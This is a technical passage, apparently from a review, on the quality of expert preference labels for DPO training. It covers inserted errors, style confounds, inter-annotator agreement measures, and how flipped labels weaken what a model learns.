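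Rao and colleagues suspected that this was common in UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 scores the answers, the best becomes the preferred output, and a random one of the other three becomes the dispreferred output. A 72-billion-parameter model checked the dispreferred outputs for them and found logical errors in 11,249, factual or calculation errors in 12,367 and fabrications in 6,515. After they inserted errors into these outputs, each count rose to more than 43,000. They conclude that the original dispreferred outputs were not reliably worse than the preferred ones. The counts support this only in part, because an answer can be worse without any of these errors, for example if it is vague or ignores half the question.

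*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a reward model to score both outputs in each pair from several open general-purpose preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. In four of these datasets, the preferred output got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, so the share of mislabelled pairs is probably lower than 20–30%, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

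Asking a model to insert an error doesn't guarantee a worse answer either, since the model may change something harmless. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to degrade health answers that clinicians had approved, and kept a degraded version only after a person confirmed that it was objectively worse in at least one respect, such as accuracy, completeness or safety. The model also had to list every passage it added or removed, which should make this check quicker. The resulting 3,027 pairs were for evaluation, but the same check would suit training data.

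### When the error is too obvious

Consider a preference pair for a question about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, in which the preferred answer is 4 grams and the dispreferred answer is 4 kilograms. The model would almost never have written "kilograms", so it has little to learn from this pair, but it can still lower its DPO loss by making "kilograms" even less likely. A dispreferred answer of 6 grams would be far more useful because the model is more likely to make that mistake.

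Rao and colleagues tested how the severity of inserted errors affects training. They had a model spoil answers to four degrees, from "minor" (a few errors) to "critical" (almost entirely wrong), and trained a separate model on each set. The average score was 64.3 before training. It rose to 66.4 with minor errors, 67.4 with moderate ones and 68.5 with major ones, but only to 64.4 with critical ones. Most of the gain from major errors came from a test of truthfulness and one set of mathematics problems, and the score on another mathematics set fell slightly.

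The answers with critical errors were also badly written. A language model told to ignore factual errors gave them 3.46 out of 10 for quality, against 6.51 for the answers with major errors. The model being trained could have recognised them by their poor writing as well as by their absurd content, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Some of the other inserted errors were also obvious. In one published example, an answer about science in Descartes' time replaces atoms with "tiny invisible fairies".

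Some evidence favours pairs with obvious differences. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs, in which the scores of the two outputs differed by one point, by two, or by three or more. On most measures, the set with the widest gap gave results a point or two better than the set with the narrowest. The paper's explanation is that a language model assigned the scores, and its mistakes are less likely to reverse a wide gap than a narrow one. A team with unreliable labels may therefore do better with clear contrasts, even if the model learns less from each pair.

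Two of the domain projects try to find pairs that are hard for the model in training, and they treat its worst mistakes in opposite ways. Li and colleagues ask the small model to judge each output as correct or incorrect. They keep a pair only if the model has more confidence in the flawed output than in the corrected one. Ming and colleagues keep every pair but multiply its DPO loss by

$$w = 1 - \frac{|p_w - p_l|}{p_w + p_l},$$

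where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the dispreferred program. The weight is 1 if the two are equally probable. It falls to 0.5 if either is three times as probable as the other, so a pair counts for less when the model strongly favours the wrong program. To compensate, they add an SFT term on the preferred program, with weight $1-w$.

If the stronger model's "correction" is legally wrong and the small model rightly disagrees with it, Li and colleagues' filter treats the disagreement as a blind spot and keeps the pair. Selecting for disagreement will tend to collect wrong labels along with hard cases, so a lawyer's time would be best spent on these pairs.

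### When most of the output is correct

A trainee solicitor asks for a summary of a lease. The dispreferred summary describes ten clauses correctly but gives the tenant's notice period for ending the lease early as three months instead of six. The preferred summary gets everything right in different words. Because the label applies to the whole dispreferred summary, it counts against the ten correct descriptions as well as the error.

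The problem here is correct text that appears only in the dispreferred output, not the proportion of text that is correct. Liu and colleagues' altered reports were correct except for one detail, but nearly all of their correct text also appeared in the preferred output, so its effects largely cancelled. The correct sentences in the lease example have no exact counterpart, so much less of their effect cancels. The damage from one pair may be small, but thousands of pairs could make the model less likely to use good wording, particularly if one source wrote all the dispreferred outputs.

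A whole answer can also be correct for a slightly different question. For example, a dispreferred answer may give a notice period that is wrong for the residential tenancy in the prompt but right for a commercial one. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) points out that a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If an answer appears only as dispreferred, training may also make it less likely for prompts where it would be right. The paper proposes adding a second pair, with a prompt that the answer fits and the answer as the preferred output. Within a specialism, this seems most useful where the same facts lead to different advice for different people, as with doses for adults and children.

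### When the outputs also differ in length or style

A radiologist's preferred report reads "Small left pleural effusion", meaning a little fluid around the left lung. The dispreferred report spends four polite sentences placing the effusion on the right. The clinical error is one word, but the model could lower the loss just by writing shorter reports.

In medical datasets, preferred and dispreferred outputs can differ in style when teams use existing reference answers as the preferred outputs. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. The reference answers were often short and structured, while the models' own answers were longer and more explanatory. After DPO on such pairs, a model copied the length of the references without becoming more accurate. Generating both outputs with the model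 being trained keeps their styles closer.

Differences in authorship can have the same effect even if the lengths match. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs in which experts wrote 91% of the preferred answers and several language models generated the dispreferred ones. The experts' answers are probably better in substance, but they also sound like expert writing, and a model could learn the experts' style without their judgement.

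Inserting errors into a finished answer doesn't always keep the style constant. Rao and colleagues found that models trained on inserted fabrications gave noticeably shorter answers. They think this hurts performance on hard reasoning problems, which often need long working. Comparing the average lengths of the preferred and dispreferred answers takes a few seconds and would reveal the gap in JurisCQAD, though a difference in tone is harder to measure.

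### Do inserted errors resemble real ones?

A model may learn to avoid inserted errors but keep making its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, studied this risk using SFT, without preference pairs, on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the worked solutions, and followed each with an announcement of the mistake and the correct step. The training loss left out the wrong steps, so the three small models were trained to notice and repair errors but not to produce them.

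To check how well the inserted errors covered real ones in multiplication, Wu and colleagues collected 100 real mistakes from each model and drew 10,000 inserted errors at the point where each mistake occurred. Between 95% and 99% of the real mistakes appeared digit for digit among the inserted ones. This is much wider coverage than anyone could expect for legal or medical errors.

The models still corrected themselves poorly. On multiplication, one model recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of real ones. Another recognised 78% of real errors but corrected only 40%, often repeating the same wrong step when it failed. The steepest fall was on Sudoku, from 94% to 8%, although the coverage check did not include Sudoku. Wu and colleagues think this is because real mistakes depend on their context. A model makes a mistake where it gives the wrong step a high probability, which also makes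 it less likely to notice the mistake afterwards.

These results show that a long list of realistic errors is not enough by itself, at least for self-correction. They don't show that preference pairs with inserted errors fail, because DPO makes the erroneous text less likely and doesn't require the model to spot an error halfway through an answer. Liu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues both measured improvements from DPO.

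In the regulatory example, the inserted errors don't resemble one of the untrained model's real mistakes. The model gave the pressure limit as 75 MPa instead of 70 because it copied the figure from the question. That is an error of about 7%, while Liu and colleagues' rule for thresholds always changes the number by 10–20% and doesn't imitate copying. The trained model still gave the correct limit in this case, so the inserted errors may not need to match real ones closely.

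In early experiments, Wu and colleagues found that language models asked to insert errors often flagged the mistake or made an implausible one. A legal reviewer could remove such answers, but could not add the kinds of error that the instructions rule out. The prompt for JurisCQAD banned invented statute numbers, and the screening for *Rubrics as Rewards* removed dangerous advice. These precautions are sensible for data that other people will use, but they leave out of training some of the worst mistakes that a legal or medical model can make. A team would have to find those in its own model's answers.

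## How far do experts agree, and why do they differ?

A second pharmacist who read the two warfarin answers would almost certainly also choose the cautious one. She might disagree with the first about a closer pair, in which both answers mention the interaction but one proposes a different antibiotic and the other a clotting test. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often, or how closely, different people give the same item the same label. Where no answer key exists, it is often the only numerical evidence of how good expert labels are, but many developers don't report it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major papers on learning from human feedback, which found that most of them gave no agreement figure.

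### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. If two lawyers each judge 100 pairs and choose the same output in 80 of them, their raw agreement is 80%. Two people choosing at random would agree on about half the pairs, so 80% is only about 30 percentage points better than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

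Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the two people each used every label as often as before but labelled without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two lawyers agree on 80 pairs out of 100. If each prefers the first output half the time, chance agreement is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and kappa is $0.3/0.5 = 0.60$. If both favour whichever output they read first, choosing it 70% of the time, but still agree on 80 pairs, chance agreement rises to $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, and kappa falls to $0.22/0.42$, or about 0.52.

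Correcting for chance can make a larger difference than this. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted rubric criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they put most criteria in the same category, so 65% agreement would be expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators, was only about 0.43.

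Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense on a graded scale. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with graded scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

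$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels picked at random from the whole dataset. An alpha of 0.80 is commonly considered good, and 0.67 is the minimum for drawing conclusions. Negative values are easy to misread because they can occur even when reviewers ignore the content. If one reviewer gives every legal memo a 4 and another gives every memo a 2, their labels for the same memo always differ, but two labels picked at random differ only about half the time, so alpha is about −1.

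The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings. In the version that matters here, it is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The rater term covers differences in strictness, and the error term covers everything else. Jafari and colleagues use a standard guideline under which ICC values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. The ICC also depends on the choice of items. If all the answers are about equally good, the variance between them is small, and the ICC can be low even when the raters never differ by more than a point.

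### Comparing whole pieces of work

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave professionals a request, its reference files and unlabelled pieces of work by models and humans to compare. Graders could prefer the model's work, prefer the human's or call a tie. Agreement between them averaged 71%, with matching verdicts counted as full agreement, a tie against a preference as half, and opposite preferences as none. Graders who picked one of the three verdicts at random would reach about 56%, so 71% is fairly modest for comparisons that took over an hour each.

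Graders agreed most when they judged the least capable models, because they could more easily tell those models' work from a professional's. Experts will probably agree less when they compare two strong outputs, and such pairs become more common as models improve.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, of 0.890 on more than 40,000 pairs of general-purpose outputs, including answers to science questions and code. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions and work experience in software engineering for the code. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first output is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

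The team cleaned the data heavily before calculating kappa. They removed every pair in which any labeller had judged both outputs invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept only the three labels closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. If four engineers label a pair 2, 2, 3 and −3, the cleaning removes the −3 and leaves three labels that nearly match. It does this whether the fourth engineer was careless or was the only one to notice that the code deletes the user's files.

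In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an earlier dataset from the same group, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest labels and dropped the most disputed pairs, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with an average preference near zero. Keeping the three closest of five labels would raise agreement even among people who labelled at random. The figure of 0.890 therefore describes a cleaned dataset, and the raw 0.489 is a better guide to how far people agree when they first read a pair.

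Weighted kappa is also an imperfect measure of agreement for DPO, which uses only the direction of a preference. If one engineer finds the first output slightly better and another finds the second slightly better, their labels are −1 and 1, and the two labels would push the model in opposite directions under DPO. Labels of 1 and 3 favour the same output, but weighted kappa penalises that difference at least as heavily.

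### Checking facts against a rubric

Experts disagree far less when they are given written criteria. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, built a benchmark of professional tasks that involve blueprints, charts, medical scans and other visual files. For each of 50 pieces of work, three experts in the field independently marked each criterion on a list as pass or fail. They agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.996).

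Singh and colleagues expected this, because each criterion states a value, a tolerance, a required field or a formatting rule. A criterion might require a drainage report to give the pipe's diameter as 300 millimetres, and two engineers can hardly disagree about whether the report does. They also limited the study to the more heavily weighted criteria and removed some redundant checks that the work passed.

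The difficult judgements were made earlier, when one professional spent three to eight hours assembling each task, solving it and writing the rubric, and a second professional reviewed it. The near-perfect agreement shows that the rubrics are clear, but another professional might have written a different rubric for the same task.

Yes/no criteria don't guarantee agreement. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two groups of physicians to check answers to Chinese clinical cases against 30 yes/no criteria each. Each group made 82,500 decisions on the same material. The study measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and equals 1 when the groups match perfectly. Scores ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers.

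Physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly sensible but only implied an important point, such as when the patient should go to hospital. Presumably some gave credit for the implication and others wanted the point stated. This kind of disagreement cannot arise over a criterion such as a pipe's diameter.

### Why these figures do not form a ranking

The studies differ in their statistics, in how much disputed material the researchers removed and in how close the outputs were, so these numbers are not evidence that software engineers agree more than lawyers, or that GDPval's professionals were careless. The two therapists who checked PsyCoPref agreed on 87% of pairs, which is higher than 71%, but all of those pairs had passed a filter for a clear gap in quality.

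Two experts judging the same texts can agree much more on some qualities than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts rated 60 items for three qualities. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. The corresponding figures for lay raters were 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, but those are intraclass correlations, so the figures don't show how large the gap between experts and lay raters is.

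An agreement figure is useful only if it is reported with details such as the exact question, how the items were chosen, the number of possible answers and what material was left out. To compare two groups of experts, a developer would have to give both the same pairs and use the same statistic.

### Why physicians split: HealthBench

HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating models' answers to health questions. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements in it, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians read a conversation and a model's answer, and marked whether the answer met one of 34 criteria. They marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgements and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. At that pass rate, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.37.

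Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the labels by source. The physician's identity explained only 2.4%, which means few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than average. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others, and the remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

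Only part of that 81.8% is disagreement between physicians. The statistical model has no term for the individual answer, so if one answer clearly tells a patient to call an ambulance and another clearly doesn't, the difference between them counts as unexplained, even if the physicians all agree on how to label each one. For yes/no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree. Here that variance is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Roughly three-fifths of the total variance is therefore disagreement, and much of the remainder probably reflects real differences between answers.

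The 2.4% also understates individual differences, because it covers only general leniency. A physician who is strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about vague wording could look average overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for such habits, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half. This suggests physicians' personal readings of particular criteria explain about 8%, several times as much as general leniency.

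Medical specialty and answer length did little to predict when physicians would disagree, and a classifier that used the full text did no better than guessing. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad answers and to split on borderline ones, though this pattern partly follows from the method, because the measure of quality came from the same labels.

Missing information was a clearer cause. For 8,526 cases, a separate group process among physicians had already classified the uncertainty in each prompt:

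| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians would disagree by 2.55, while real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. If a question about warfarin doesn't say when the patient last had a clotting test, for example, physicians may disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the patient. One might assume the test was yesterday and accept a short answer, while another assumes it was months ago and marks the same answer as unsafe.

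The result for medical ambiguity is more surprising, and it may depend on the yes/no format. If the evidence doesn't show which of two drugs is better, physicians can still agree on whether an answer states this. But if the two answers in a preference pair recommend different drugs, physicians who agree that the evidence is inconclusive still have to choose one, and their choices could well differ.

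Even the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so the cause of most disagreements is unknown. 94.1% of the cases had two physician graders, so a typical disagreement is one vote against one. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show whether a disagreement reflects a lasting difference of opinion or a judgement that a physician might reverse on a second grading.

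Incomplete prompts also divide people who compare whole outputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disputed pairs from two general-purpose datasets and assigned one or more causes to each. An underspecified task contributed to 20% of the disputes in one dataset and 22% in the other. Differing tastes in length were about twice as common, at 38% and 44%, while errors in the outputs contributed to only 14% and 24%. These percentages are approximate, because the three researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Specialists may care less about length than general annotators do, but it isn't safe to assume they ignore it.

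### Why three psychiatrists disagreed

Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, to rate 360 answers from four language models. The researchers wrote the users' messages, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated every answer independently, from 1 to 5 on each of eight factors.

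| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
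| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every ICC for a single psychiatrist is poor by the usual guideline. Averaging $k$ raters gives an ICC of $k \cdot \text{ICC}/(1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC})$, where ICC is the single-rater value, so larger panels give more reliable scores. For boundaries, the average would need about 16 psychiatrists to reach 0.60, the threshold for "good", if the others disagreed as these three did. Jafari and colleagues doubt that such an average would be useful, because it could describe a standard that no psychiatrist holds.

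Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, while psychiatrist A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. According to the interviews, C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, and the 90-minute session had not resolved the difference.

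This difference in strictness also explains the negative alpha. Jafari and colleagues interpret it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so the three tended weakly to rank the answers in the same order and disagreed mainly about how high the standard should be.

The interviews also showed broader differences. A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and not try again. C put the most weight on the user's culture and circumstances, which are rarely clear from a single message. B also doubted that any of these judgements could be checked, since there is no objective test for a good response.

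Jafari and colleagues describe C as consistently strict, but the way they define the scales casts doubt on this. They define 5 as the best score on every factor, yet they read C's scores above 4.7 on the two harm factors as a judgement that the answers were dangerous. If 5 does mean best, C found the answers safer than the other two did.

Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. Scores lay an average of 0.598 points from their mean for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.566 for self-harm, though the figure was marginally higher, at 0.602, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. Answers about ADHD had the lowest figure, 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest. For comparison, scores of 3, 4 and 4 lie an average of 0.44 from their mean, and scores of 3, 4 and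 5 lie 0.67 from theirs. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and differ over how firmly a model should direct somebody in danger.

They also doubt that more training or discussion would resolve such differences, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a professional conviction. A more specific rubric for boundaries would probably raise agreement a good deal. If the rubric required each answer to include a reminder that it comes from an AI, all three psychiatrists could check for the reminder as easily as the MKA experts check a measurement. But A and C would still disagree about whether the rubric should include that rule, and the rubric's author would have made that decision for them.

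Other experts on emotional support have agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.80 for soothing. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts mostly agreed when rating conversations, with some reasonable disagreements. The psychiatrists' results therefore shouldn't be generalized to the whole field. Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof and want others to repeat it with more experts.

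### How the two studies fit together

The HealthBench analysis found almost no effect of physicians' general leniency, while the psychiatrists differed consistently and by a lot. The study designs may explain much of this difference. A physician who marks whether an answer recommends emergency care has little room to be strict or generous, whereas a psychiatrist who rates empathy from 1 to 5 has to decide what a 3 means. Group size also matters, because one unusual physician among 186 barely affects the total variance, while C supplied a third of the psychiatrists' ratings.

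HealthBench is the better evidence on narrow criteria because it covers so many physicians, but it includes no interviews, so their reasons are unknown. The psychiatrists all rated the same answers and explained their thinking, which makes their differences much easier to interpret. However, three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession. They were also interviewed after the ratings, so some of their explanations may be justifications they came up with afterwards.

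Choosing the better of two outputs differs from both tasks, though like the psychiatrists' task it requires each expert to decide how much safety, warmth and accuracy matter. General strictness mostly cancels out in a comparison, because a strict expert marks down both outputs. C's rule could decide the choice if only one answer mentions that it comes from an AI, but it has no effect if neither does. These psychiatrists would therefore probably choose different outputs less often than their low ICCs suggest, though they would still disagree on pairs that set one priority against another.

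### Do experts have a settled preference to report?

Both studies assume that each expert holds a view and that the label records it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question this for human feedback in general. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. A label can also reflect careless reading or a different understanding of a word such as "helpful".

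Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people's preferences are stable by finding cases where the same person rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

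The less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, though inattention might explain part of the pattern. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

These were general annotators, but specialists can also be inconsistent, even on questions they face at work, where we would expect them to be more consistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases with atypia, a borderline category. Experts may be even less consistent on questions that don't come up in their work. For example, an experienced psychiatrist may never have had to decide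 how often a chatbot should mention that it is not a doctor.

### What 71% agreement could mean

Suppose that two experts choose between two outputs with no ties, that one output really is better, and that each expert makes mistakes independently with probability $e$. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.71$$

This gives $e \approx 0.18$, meaning each expert would mislabel about 18% of pairs. The majority label from three experts is wrong if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$, or about 8%. With five experts, it would be about 4%. GDPval's 71% includes ties, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of how often its graders were wrong.

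The calculation depends on errors being independent and equally likely on every pair, but real errors tend to collect on hard items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts sorting texts into categories agreed 93% of the time on texts where language models also agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. If a third of the pairs in a dataset were as easy as the first group and the rest as hard as the second, overall agreement would still be 71%. A majority vote of three experts would then be wrong on about 13% of pairs, nearly all of them hard.

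A shared bias does more damage, because it makes experts agree on the wrong answer. Suppose that on a tenth of the pairs, a confident tone misleads every expert, and that their errors on the other pairs are independent. The same 71% agreement then implies much worse labels:

| What lies behind 71% agreement | One expert is wrong | A majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equally likely on every pair | 18% | 8% |
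| Independent errors, mostly on hard pairs | 20% | 13% |
| A shared bias on 10% of pairs, independent errors on the rest | 28% | 20% |

Adding more experts with this bias could not bring the error rate below 10%. The bias also raises agreement, so it can't be detected from the agreement figure. Language models are a real example of judges who agree more with one another than with experts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), one model that compared replies to hateful posts had an average kappa of 0.390 with eleven other models but only 0.107 with human experts.

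The calculation does not apply when experts disagree on principle. Suppose that half of all psychiatrists put safety first and half put the user's engagement first, that none of them makes mistakes, and that the two groups choose different outputs on 58% of pairs. Two psychiatrists picked at random would agree on all the other pairs and on half of the contested ones, which again makes 71%. No expert has an error rate in this case, because the contested pairs have no single right label. The majority label from a panel of three depends on which group holds more seats, and a new panel of three would reverse 29% of all labels on average. A larger panel would not settle the contested pairs, because there are no errors to average out.

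## What do wrong labels do to the trained model?

If two experts agree on 71% of pairs and their errors are independent, each of them mislabels about 18%. Random errors like these weaken the preference a model learns but rarely reverse it. Errors that consistently favour one direction can reverse it, and collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help. Nearly all the controlled experiments study random errors, because researchers can create them by swapping (usually called "flipping") the two outputs in a random share of pairs.

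### The arithmetic of random flips

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful expert prefers output A to output B, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a slip then reverses the label. The dataset marks A as preferred if the expert preferred A and made no slip, or preferred B and did make one. The probability of this is

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon.$$

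If experts prefer one answer with probability $p = 0.9$ and a fraction $\varepsilon = 0.18$ of the labels are flipped, that answer is labelled as preferred with probability $\tilde p \approx 0.76$. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between the two answers' scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the difference learned from the labels falls from about 2.2 to 1.1. The same answer still scores higher as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, because $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$.

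| True preference probability | True score difference | Taught with 18% flips | Taught with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.13 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.47 | 0.40 |

Wrong labels shrink the learned score difference most for the clearest preferences. With correct labels, the model learns a score difference eleven times as large from a near-unanimous judgement as from a 60–40 split. With 18% of labels flipped, that ratio falls below six. This is a problem in specialist fields, where near-unanimous judgements are often about safety.

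The DPO gradient shows how this happens during training. Take a group of similar pairs that every careful expert would order the same way, and suppose the model cannot tell which labels are wrong. At the start, every pair has the same factor of 0.5, so 82% of the pairs push the model one way, 18% push it back, and the net update is 64% of what correct labels would give. As the margin $m$ grows, the factor for the correct labels shrinks and the factor for the wrong ones grows. The two sides balance when

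$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 1.5 at 18% flips. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.5 needs a relative change of 15 in log-probability, so a short training run may end before it reaches this limit.

Flipped labels also increase the number of pairs needed for training. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped, a corrected version of DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.4 at 18%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. By this measure, 250 expert pairs with 18% flips are equivalent to about 100 clean ones. The proof covers a simplified class of models, so these figures are only a rough guide for a real language model.

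### What the flip experiments found

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is an early systematic study of wrong labels. The researchers trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that is small and old by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply helpfully in conversations. A larger "gold" reward model labelled every pair and later judged the trained model's outputs. Because the gold model defined what counted as better, the labels contained no errors until the researchers corrupted them.

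Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, which falls by a fifth as noise rises from 0 to 10% but halves as it rises from 30% to 40%. DPO still improved the model at 45% noise, but made it slightly worse when the labels were completely random.

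Gao and colleagues also tried errors that were more likely when two outputs had similar scores, which is closer to how people make mistakes. At the same overall rate, these errors did about as much harm as random flips but were easier to remove. Keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores improved the results, even when this discarded more than half the data. This filtering didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Raising $\beta$ to hold the model closer to the reference model generally didn't help either.

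Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, found much less damage. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) dataset, and separately on 20,000 from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output was more helpful than a reference response. On HH, DPO's win rate was 84.5% with no added label flips, 81.8% with 20% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 30% and 79.6% with 40%. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 60.3% to 55.5%.

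### Why the damage differs

The two studies measure win rate against different baselines and with different judges. Gao and colleagues compare the trained model with the same model before DPO, so a win rate of 50% means that DPO achieved nothing. Nishimori and colleagues compare it with a fixed response, so their win rate includes what the model could already do before DPO. A model that learned nothing from the pairs could still score well above 50% on HH. Gao's gold model measures exactly the preference that the model was trained on, whereas GPT-4o-mini's judgments of helpfulness may only partly match HH's labels.

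A dataset with no added noise can still contain wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of UltraFeedback's original labels. If these were all labelling errors, which is unlikely, adding 40% flips would raise the total error rate from 23% to about 45%, and a model trained on the original labels would already learn little more than half of the true lean. Experiments that add flips therefore measure only the harm from the extra errors, not the harm from errors already in the data.

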